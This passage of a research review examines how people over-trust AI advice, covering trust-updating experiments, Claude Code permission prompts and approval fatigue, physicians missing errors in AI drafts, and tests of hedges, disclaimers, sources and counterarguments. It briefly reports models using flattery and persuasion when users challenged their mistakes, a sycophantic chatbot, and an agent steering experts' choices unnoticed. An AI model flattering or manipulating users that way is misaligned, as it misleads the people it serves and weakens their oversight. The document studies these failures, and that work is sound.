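In the fifth conversation, participants already had their own answer, and the adviser openly disagreed with it. A user who asks an assistant to summarize a contract usually has no summary of her own to compare, so nothing prompts her to hesitate. However, the participants had no money at stake and the model had been instructed to persuade them, which may have made them give in more often than they would at work.

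### Beliefs that stay put

Researchers can track how trust changes from one answer to the next by asking people for their opinion of the AI after every outcome. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did ten trials of grammar, ten of travel planning and ten of questions about pictures. On each trial, they saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The experiment produced 7,200 estimates.

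The estimate did not change in 67.3 per cent of trials, and it changed by less than five points in another 9 per cent.

The researchers compared these changes with those of an ideal learner. If a person starts with the belief that the AI is right a share *p* of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on *S* observed answers, then after *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones the ideal estimate is

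(*S* × *p* + *r*)/(*S* + *r* + *w*).

On average, people moved about half as far as they should have under this formula. This doesn't necessarily make them slow learners, because the average combines many estimates that did not move with a smaller number that did. Among the estimates that moved, the average response was 95 per cent of the ideal. That figure can't show how well people learn overall, because it excludes the estimates that did not move, which may have been failures to learn.

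A person can learn from an answer without changing the estimate she reports. Suppose someone starts at 80 per cent with *S* equal to 10, follows the formula exactly, and rounds her reports to the nearest ten. After one, two and three correct answers, her belief is 81.8, 83.3 and 84.6 per cent, and she reports 80 every time. She reports 90 only after the fourth, when her belief reaches 85.7 per cent. If the first answer had been wrong, her belief would have dropped to 72.7 per cent and her report to 70.

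As this invented example suggests, a run of correct answers may barely change what people say about an assistant, even while their trust is growing. In the real data, too, people were more likely to change their estimates after a surprising outcome. The researchers' main statistical model implies that, for someone who thinks the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds of changing the estimate are about three times as high after a failure as after a success. When estimates did change, the change after a failure differed from the change after a success by about 19 points.

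People may have left an estimate unchanged because they were rounding, had tired of moving the slider, or did not care enough to report a small change. These explanations look the same in the data as a real failure to learn. Some people probably did fail to learn. Those who never changed an estimate in all 30 trials saw outcomes about as surprising as everyone else's, but at the end of a task their estimates were off by 30 points on average, compared with 21 for the others.

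Participants changed their estimates in about 37 per cent of cases in the first three trials of each task and in about 30 per cent after that. Early answers may shape opinions more than later ones, although participants may just have become less careful about reporting their estimates.

Psychologists studied first impressions of simpler systems before chatbots became common. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts were put off by its mistakes and were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when it beat a human forecaster. In 2020 Mahsan Nourani and colleagues compared people who encountered an image classifier's errors at the beginning of a session with people who encountered them at the end. Early errors lowered trust for the rest of the session among participants who knew the subject. Novices relied on the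 classifier too much because they could not recognise its errors.

### Overreliance without a run

If trust is high from the start, people should accept bad advice from an AI that has never given them a good answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They chose six questions that the AI model nearly always got wrong, all about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People could always decline to answer.

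In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 and 3 per cent. In later experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of an experiment in which they were reminded of these amounts before every question.

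| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, nothing at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Financial incentives helped a little. People with money at stake asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake, and they gave more correct answers. But they still did much worse than people without AI. Under the payment rule, their answers amount to an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI.

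At these stakes, answering pays whenever a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In a similar experiment, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, while people without AI rated theirs at 38. Given what they believed, the people with AI were right to answer rather than decline. Their mistake was believing the AI, and raising the stakes corrects a false belief only if it leads people to examine that belief.

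Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants got no feedback, so they did not know this, and many had presumably had useful answers from chatbots before. Whether they were unreasonable depends on what they could have known about the AI. The researchers did not measure that or record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere. The experiment also doesn't show how people behave when an AI is mostly right, since the researchers chose questions to make the AI fail.

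In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had 1,372 people answer puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers used an AI chatbot with hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong answer to others.

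People chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. Compared with people without AI, those with the chatbot in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

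Shaw and Nave's last experiment added payment for correct answers and feedback after each puzzle. These changes may have weakened the effect somewhat, but a faulty chatbot still made people less accurate. Feedback had a strong effect in Jones's experiments, where the adviser was always wrong and people could learn to ignore it. When a chatbot is sometimes right, people learn from feedback that it makes mistakes, but not how to tell which answers are wrong. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, their experiment can't show the effect of feedback alone.

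In both sets of experiments, people relied too much on AI even without a run of successes. But their high initial trust may have come from a run before the experiment. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years has already seen hundreds of apparently correct answers, and researchers will record the resulting trust as high from the start. To separate the effect of past use from trust that does not depend on it, researchers would have to recruit people with little experience of AI or introduce a system that people do not regard as just another chatbot.

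### With a search engine one click away

The experiments so far measured whether people accepted an AI's answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also recorded whether people checked them. Its 199 participants each got six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer to each, three right and three wrong in random order. A button below the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

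People mostly had fixed habits, with 82 opening websites other than AI tools on all six questions and 63 never doing so. Only 54 did so on some questions and not others. Neither the correctness of the chatbot's current answer nor that of its first answer had a significant effect on whether people checked. If anything, people whose first answer from the chatbot was correct were slightly more likely to check websites later, whereas complacency would have made them less likely to. This is weak evidence about first impressions, though, because the researchers never told people which answers were correct.

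People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources. But the researchers asked about trust only after the task, so what people found or failed to find could have affected their answers. In the same sample, frequent chatbot users reported more trust. Good experiences may have increased their trust, or these users may have used chatbots more because they already trusted them.

Checking more websites did not make people more accurate. One reason may be that, for each question, the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. When the question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito, and the right answer was the Champawat tigress. A user who searched quickly could find a page about deadly mosquitoes and feel reassured. Like the Royal Majesty's position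 alarm, a search is a poor check when it relies on the same mistaken information as the answer.

The sample probably contains too many careful people. Most of those invited dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software, and people who know that someone is recording their searches may search more. Even so, nearly a third never opened an ordinary website to check an answer, although the search button was right below the chatbot.

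An AI's tone may also affect how readily people accept its answers, whatever its record of accuracy. Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a warm chatbot that used emojis and called each question amazing. Those participants agreed with wrong answers more often than participants with a neutral chatbot, though both groups checked about as much. In Jones's conversations, people were more likely to give in when the adviser's first message flattered them. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

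Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves experts in physics, logic or probability resisted the adviser no better than others did. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted it better, and Shaw and Nave found the same.

### Which experiments vary the run

Only Jones's experiments assigned different AI track records to different people, which is necessary to show that a run of correct answers has an effect. The other experiments show how people respond to AI advice in general.

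| Experiments | Does the AI's record differ by design? | Feedback on correct answers | Main behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Yes: four, two or none of four answers right | For some people | Accepting the AI's answer |
| Biswas and colleagues | No: everyone sees successes and failures | Always | Estimating the AI's accuracy |
| Shaw and Nave | No: right and wrong answers mixed for each person | In one experiment, with payment | Answering correctly with AI help |
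| Marcoccia and colleagues | No: nearly every answer wrong | None | Declining to answer |
| Yazan and colleagues | No: three right and three wrong in random order | None | Visiting other sources |

The random order in the study by Yazan and colleagues gave some people up to three correct answers in a row, but the researchers analysed only the effect of the first answer. The experiments that deliberately varied the length of the run did not let people check the answers, so none of the studies measured how a longer run affects checking. A test of complacency would need to vary the run and record checking, with far more than four correct answers before the error.

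## Evidence from people using AI at work and in daily life

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has come closest to measuring whether people check an AI less as a session goes on. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before running a command, so that the user could read the command and refuse it.

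### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers whom the company paid through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

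Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The catch rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, the overall figure is accurate to within about two percentage points, but the late figure comes from fewer people. If no group did better than 17 per cent, an average of 13.6 per cent means that at most about 300 testers had already seen 50 prompts, and that about 15 of them refused the command. If the group was close to that size, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

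Either learned trust or fatigue could explain the drop, as in Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, where people caught a late failure less often than an early one. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the problem "approval fatigue" and describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. That description fits learned trust as well as fatigue.

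The testers who saw the command late may also have differed from those who saw it early. Anthropic does not say that it chose the command's position at random. If the command appeared after a set time, for example, the testers who had seen the most prompts by then would be those who approved fastest, and they might have missed the command even if it had come earlier.

Whatever caused the drop does not explain most of the misses, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may have trusted the agent from the start, or expected dangerous commands to be rare, which makes people miss more of them (the low-prevalence effect). Some may have read the command and not recognised the danger. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which would help show whether they were poor at spotting danger or just reluctant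 to object.

The testers also had little to lose, because a command that wiped a database in the test environment would not have wiped their own. Some of them may therefore have been sensible rather than complacent. Developers protecting their own work might catch more. But they might also catch less, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic published these results to explain why an automated check would replace manual approval as the default. Because a low human catch rate supports that decision, an independent repetition would be valuable, preferably one that reports how many testers saw the command at each stage. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when changing important live systems. The experiment suggests they will often review them badly, unless higher stakes make them much more careful.

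### What approval rates show

People approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click without reading. A high approval rate alone is not evidence of complacency, because if one command in 1,000 deserves refusal, a user who reads every command and judges each one perfectly will approve 99.9 per cent. An earlier Anthropic article gave the figure as 93 per cent. The increase could mean that users have become less careful, that Claude proposes fewer bad commands, or that different people now use Claude Code.

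Lijo's reasoning about when to check a draft applies to commands too. Suppose that reading a command properly takes 10 seconds, and that repairing the damage from an unnoticed dangerous one takes an eight-hour working day. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, approving commands unread loses an average of 29 seconds per command, so a user should read them. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, the average loss is 3 seconds, and reading takes more time than it saves. The approval rate alone cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

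When Claude shows users a plan of what it intends to do, they reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for individual commands. Blanket trust in the agent can't fully explain why they approve so many commands, because it would lead them to accept its plans too. Fatigue is harder to rule out, since users usually see a plan before most of the commands.

A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, not because she has found a mistake. Users also seem to regard planning as their own job. 虎嗅网's *40万次Claude Code真实对话分析* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, while the AI made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. It makes sense for a user with limited attention to focus on the plan, but reading it won't protect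 her from a dangerous command that the agent runs while following it.

The 97 per cent approval rate also leaves out much of the most important behaviour, because it counts only responses to permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

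### Does experience make users complacent?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with about 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

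These two changes fit complacency, but they also fit a better way of supervising.

| Change with experience | If users are becoming complacent | If users are supervising better |
|---|---|---|
| More sessions without manual approval | They have noticed few problems and stopped looking | They no longer spend attention on trivial steps |
| More interruptions | They now notice mid-task some mistakes that they would once have refused in advance | They watch the work and know when to step in |

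Anthropic favours the explanation that users supervise better. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns pass without intervening. Whether that is a problem depends on how many of those turns contained serious mistakes, which the usage data don't show.

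Users often interrupt an AI agent for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed what they wanted. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3 per cent of turns.

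The increase in interruptions among experienced users may come from longer turns rather than closer attention. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval can work for longer at a stretch, which gives the user more time to interrupt. If a user is equally likely to interrupt in any given minute, doubling the length of a turn raises the chance of an interruption from 5 per cent to almost 10, which is about the increase Anthropic found.

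The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so these users averaged at least five sessions a day. Someone that keen on the agent may have been happy to let it work alone from the first week. To show that experience changes people, researchers would have to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th.

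New users may also keep approving commands by hand because they have not yet found the setting that changes this default. Claude Code improved, too, between August and December 2025. Its success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, and they intervened an average of 3.3 times per session, down from 5.4. That improvement alone would justify some drop in supervision.

Users who want to check an AI's work may not have time. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, summarises an October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce. The agents that employees started and steered worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken more than half the working week, even for non-technical staff. Fortin's article appeared on an AI product's blog, but the figures come from Anthropic's own study. With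 that much output, even a well-rested person who doesn't greatly trust the agent will leave a lot unread, and telling her to be more careful won't give her time to read it.

### Doctors and lawyers

Researchers have measured more directly in medicine how often people catch AI errors. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a digest of the study, reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average and that only one physician addressed all four.

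Many physicians edited a draft without fixing its error. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the error properly, but only 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts went out unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Roughly six physicians per draft therefore changed something else and left the error in. Hospitals and software companies that count edits as careful review will overestimate how many errors their staff catch.

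These misses did not follow a long run of correct answers. More than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, so a careful reader would soon have found a reason for caution. High initial trust is a better explanation, and 90 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. But they may have agreed partly because they had missed the errors. We also can't tell from the study how many mistakes the physicians would have made writing replies themselves, because they all worked from AI drafts.

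Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although the laboratory experiments on automation suggested that readers would miss omissions more often than fabrications. But there were only four faulty drafts, so the result could easily depend on which facts the researchers left out or changed.

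The physicians in Biro's study got a draft for every message and did not answer real patients. At work, clinicians can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they often do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs from 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024, and found that they used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Use rose from 12 to 20 per cent after the health system improved its instructions to the AI. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other real-world trials also used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used.

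We therefore can't conclude that two thirds of the errors in AI drafts reach patients. But low use of the drafts is only partly reassuring, because clinicians will discard drafts that look bad but may use one with a wrong dose that looks plausible. The logs show whether a clinician used a draft, but not whether they checked the patient's record first.

Doctors also use AI to write consultation notes, and long runs of correct notes may be rare. Fox and colleagues cite a companion study of 565 notes written by three commercial products, in which 31.3 per cent had at least one verified failure. If that rate is typical and failures occur independently, a doctor has only about a 2 per cent chance of getting ten faultless notes in a row. A doctor who thinks her last ten notes were perfect has therefore probably missed at least one failure.

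In law, the most visible evidence is court filings with citations that an AI invented. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT in 2023 to research a brief that cited several nonexistent court decisions. He told the court in an affidavit that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before and had not known that its answers could be false. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. By his account, then, he trusted ChatGPT without having seen a run of good legal answers from it.

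Cases like this show that some lawyers skip a basic check, but not how common that is. Fabrications never appear in court records if a lawyer catches them before filing, or if the judge and the other side also miss them, so nobody can calculate from the filings how often lawyers catch fabrications.

### A month with an AI fact-checker

Most studies of AI advice last an hour or less, but researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and their images were genuine, sometimes with an AI chatbot and sometimes alone. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that participants were 21 per cent more accurate in sessions with the chatbot. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study, though about a quarter felt they were improving.

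This is a loss of skill, which is different from complacency but makes it more harmful. The share of errors a user catches depends on how often she checks and how well she recognises errors. If she checks half of the answers and recognises 80 per cent of the errors in them, she catches 40 per cent of all errors. If her recognition rate falls to 65 per cent, she catches only 32.5 per cent, even if she checks as often as before. She may not notice the change, and a warning to check more would not restore the skill.

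The researchers also classified a fifth of the participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. These participants may have come to trust the chatbot as they used it because of its good record, or they may have lost interest in the task over the month. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers identified the group by interpreting how people behaved and did not give other people a less accurate chatbot for comparison.

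The 15-point drop has other possible explanations. MIT News does not mention a comparison group that judged headlines without AI for the month, and such a group might also have become bored or less accurate. The researchers had only about 50 validated news items, so the later ones might have been harder. People who are used to having help may also put less effort into a session without it, which would lower their scores even if their skill had not changed.

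### People's own accounts of their checking

In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who use AI in jobs ranging from social work to programming. The researchers asked each person for three real examples of using AI at work and how much critical thinking each had involved, and collected more than 900 examples (Al-Sibai, 2025, *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI*). People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking.

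This pattern could reflect complacency, but it could also reflect a sensible division of effort. The researchers noted that critical engagement might suffer particularly in routine or lower-stakes tasks. Someone who asks an AI to alphabetize a list has good reason both to trust it and to think little about the result. The survey could not measure whether the AI's answers were right, so it can't distinguish people who checked too little from people whose tasks needed little checking.

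It also cannot show whether the trust or the lack of critical thinking came first. Asking the same people again after several months would help, especially if researchers could also inspect the work.

People may not know how much an AI has influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in 2026 with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each specialist used Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, the researchers picked at random which option Claude Code would favour, and did not tell the specialists.

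The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, and many changed their minds to do so. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Analysts with more research experience or higher self-rated expertise were not reliably less likely to be swayed.

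Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because both options were reasonable. According to the same report, 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so the AI may not explain the whole difference, but the analysts had some reason to respect its advice. The trial has other limits: two of its three authors work at Anthropic, the third was in the company's fellowship programme, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

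The random choice of options makes the agent's influence clear, but only 15 per cent of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, while 77 per cent repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The survey of 319 workers has this weakness, since a person who mistakes the AI's reasoning for her own may sincerely report that she thought hard about the answer.

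## Experiments on uncertainty signals and other prompts to check

Most of the analysts who adopted Claude Code's choices seem not to have noticed its influence, so advice to watch how much they relied on it would probably not have helped them. An assistant could instead show people which of its answers may be wrong. It can state how confident it is, hedge in words, mark the doubtful part, argue against its own answer, link to sources, or make the user wait. Researchers have tried each of these, usually in one short session with an AI that was wrong on a third to a half of the questions.

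### What people infer from an answer

A language model calculates a probability for each word it might write next. The probability it gives its chosen answer is often a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but users don't normally see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how much of this information people can recover from the text. In their first experiments, 122 people read answers and explanations from three models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

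For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Another 179 people read explanations in which the model was described as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". They were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

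Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an assistant's wording matched its probabilities, by keeping only the judgments in which the two matched. In these, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not improve, because most people knew too little to do better than the model even when its wording signalled doubt. Those who rejected its answer were right only 33 per cent of the time.

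The wording of a hedge matters too. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with an AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but", and that an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but") worked less well.

Models' unprompted hedges are a weak guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a test in which hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent. But 75 per cent of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed them. Some of the questions didn't specify which person or thing they were about, and the models stated their assumption or noted the gap in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

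Asking a model to state its confidence as a number does not solve the problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, with a larger gap on hard tasks, though they were underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who relies on the number will therefore be misled most on hard questions, where she most needs a warning. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.

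### Marking the doubtful part

A single score for a long answer does not show the reader which parts to check. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and let them open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty signal, another saw a single score for each answer, and a third saw words shaded according to the model's probabilities. The fourth saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

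None of the signals made people more accurate, and all four groups got between 62 and 66 per cent of the questions right. Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, 73 per cent of the time compared with 67 per cent with no signal. Agreement rose by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. The diagram reduced checking: people who saw it opened links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for people who saw no signal, and searched the web less too.

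They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. That would be sensible if the scores were reliable, but models often give high scores to wrong answers. The scores for the shading came from word probabilities, while those for the other two displays came from the model's own estimates, so the level of detail may not explain all of the differences.

*U-Lens* (2026), which is about long answers, describes the reader's job as locating, evaluating and then responding to uncertainty. Shading helps only with locating it, and can mislead even there. A word may have a low probability because the model could equally well have used a synonym.

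### Disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared shaded words with a disclaimer after every answer that reminded people to verify the information, and with advice that implied an answer without stating it. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from the language model GPT-4o. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

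| Form of the advice | Accepted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With doubtful words shaded | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Shading and implied answers made people more resistant to wrong advice but also seemed to make them reject more correct advice. Only the disclaimer reliably improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting correct advice. Even that result is fragile, because it only just reached the usual standard of significance and nothing improved the balance on the bean jars.

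Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, while someone who has used an assistant for a year may have seen the same one thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn that the disclaimer's effect may not last, since people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the experiments, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as much as those who saw no warning. Specific warnings look more promising. When researchers told people what kinds of case an AI tended to get wrong, people caught more of its errors in all three subject areas tested.

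A warning can also change what people think of an AI without changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, but they remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, and it tested flattery, which is harder to check than a factual claim.

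### Sources

Links to sources can make checking quicker, which in Lijo's model is the surest way to let fewer errors through. To test whether links help, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to real and mostly accurate sources, and some with both.

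| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources were the only addition that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But assistants nearly always explain their answers, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation plus sources. In that comparison, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by only 6 points.

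Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may simply have been more careful.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found even less interest in sources among users of several commercial chatbots. Even ChatGPT's users, who were the most active, opened only about 12 per cent of its references. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. A link that nobody opens can do harm if it makes an answer look better supported. Some of Theta's users said that the mere presence of sources made its answers more credible.

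Contradictions in an answer also make people more cautious. When Theta's explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 70 per cent of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Readers may lose this clue as models write more coherently.

### Pauses and arguments against the answer

Psychologists call a step that interrupts people before they accept advice a "cognitive forcing function". The system may delay its answer, ask users for their own answer first, or ask them to consider what could go wrong. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps on people judging meals with an AI's suggestions, and found that the steps led them to accept fewer wrong ones. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a problem for companies that want to keep their users.

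These steps give people time to think, but as *VArify* (2026) points out, they do not show where the error is. A compulsory step can also become a formality. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI literature-review system that stops at set points until the researcher approves its work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 people said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking, though this figure reflects stated intentions rather than observed behaviour.

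An argument against an AI's answer gives people something specific to think about. Assistants don't always offer one, even when users object. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a study of management consultants who challenged a model's mistakes. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery.

### Thirty decisions in sequence

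Most of these experiments used the same signals whatever the user's state of mind. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether an assistant should intervene only when the user's trust is very high or very low. People made 30 decisions in a row. Each time, they chose an answer alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and chose again. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

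People with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients from a list of four conditions. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its accuracy. One version stated its confidence accurately and was right 71 per cent of the time. The other was overconfident and right 64 per cent of the time. Only the first version advised the doctors, who were right 74 per cent of the time without it.

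Before testing any remedy, the researchers looked at cases where people had first disagreed with the AI, and compared their trust ratings with their next decisions. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8 per cent otherwise. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40 per cent otherwise.

These figures don't show that a run of correct answers caused the extra mistakes. The researchers pooled decisions from different people, so the high-trust group includes people who trusted the AI from the start as well as those who came to trust it. Long runs were also rare, because an AI that is right 71 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of getting any given ten consecutive answers right.

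At trust ratings of 9 or 10, the AI gave a reason its own answer might be wrong. In one case it kept its diagnosis of acute laryngitis but pointed out that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis. GPT-4o had written such an argument against every option, including the correct ones. At these ratings, the arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 to 23 per cent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 per cent, depending on the task and the version of the AI.

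When the AI argued against itself on every question, the benefit was smaller. With the overconfident AI, high-trust decisions were worse than with no arguments. This supports using such arguments sparingly, but the comparison is not quite fair, because someone who still rates an AI at 9 after hearing it argue against itself every time is probably unusually trusting.

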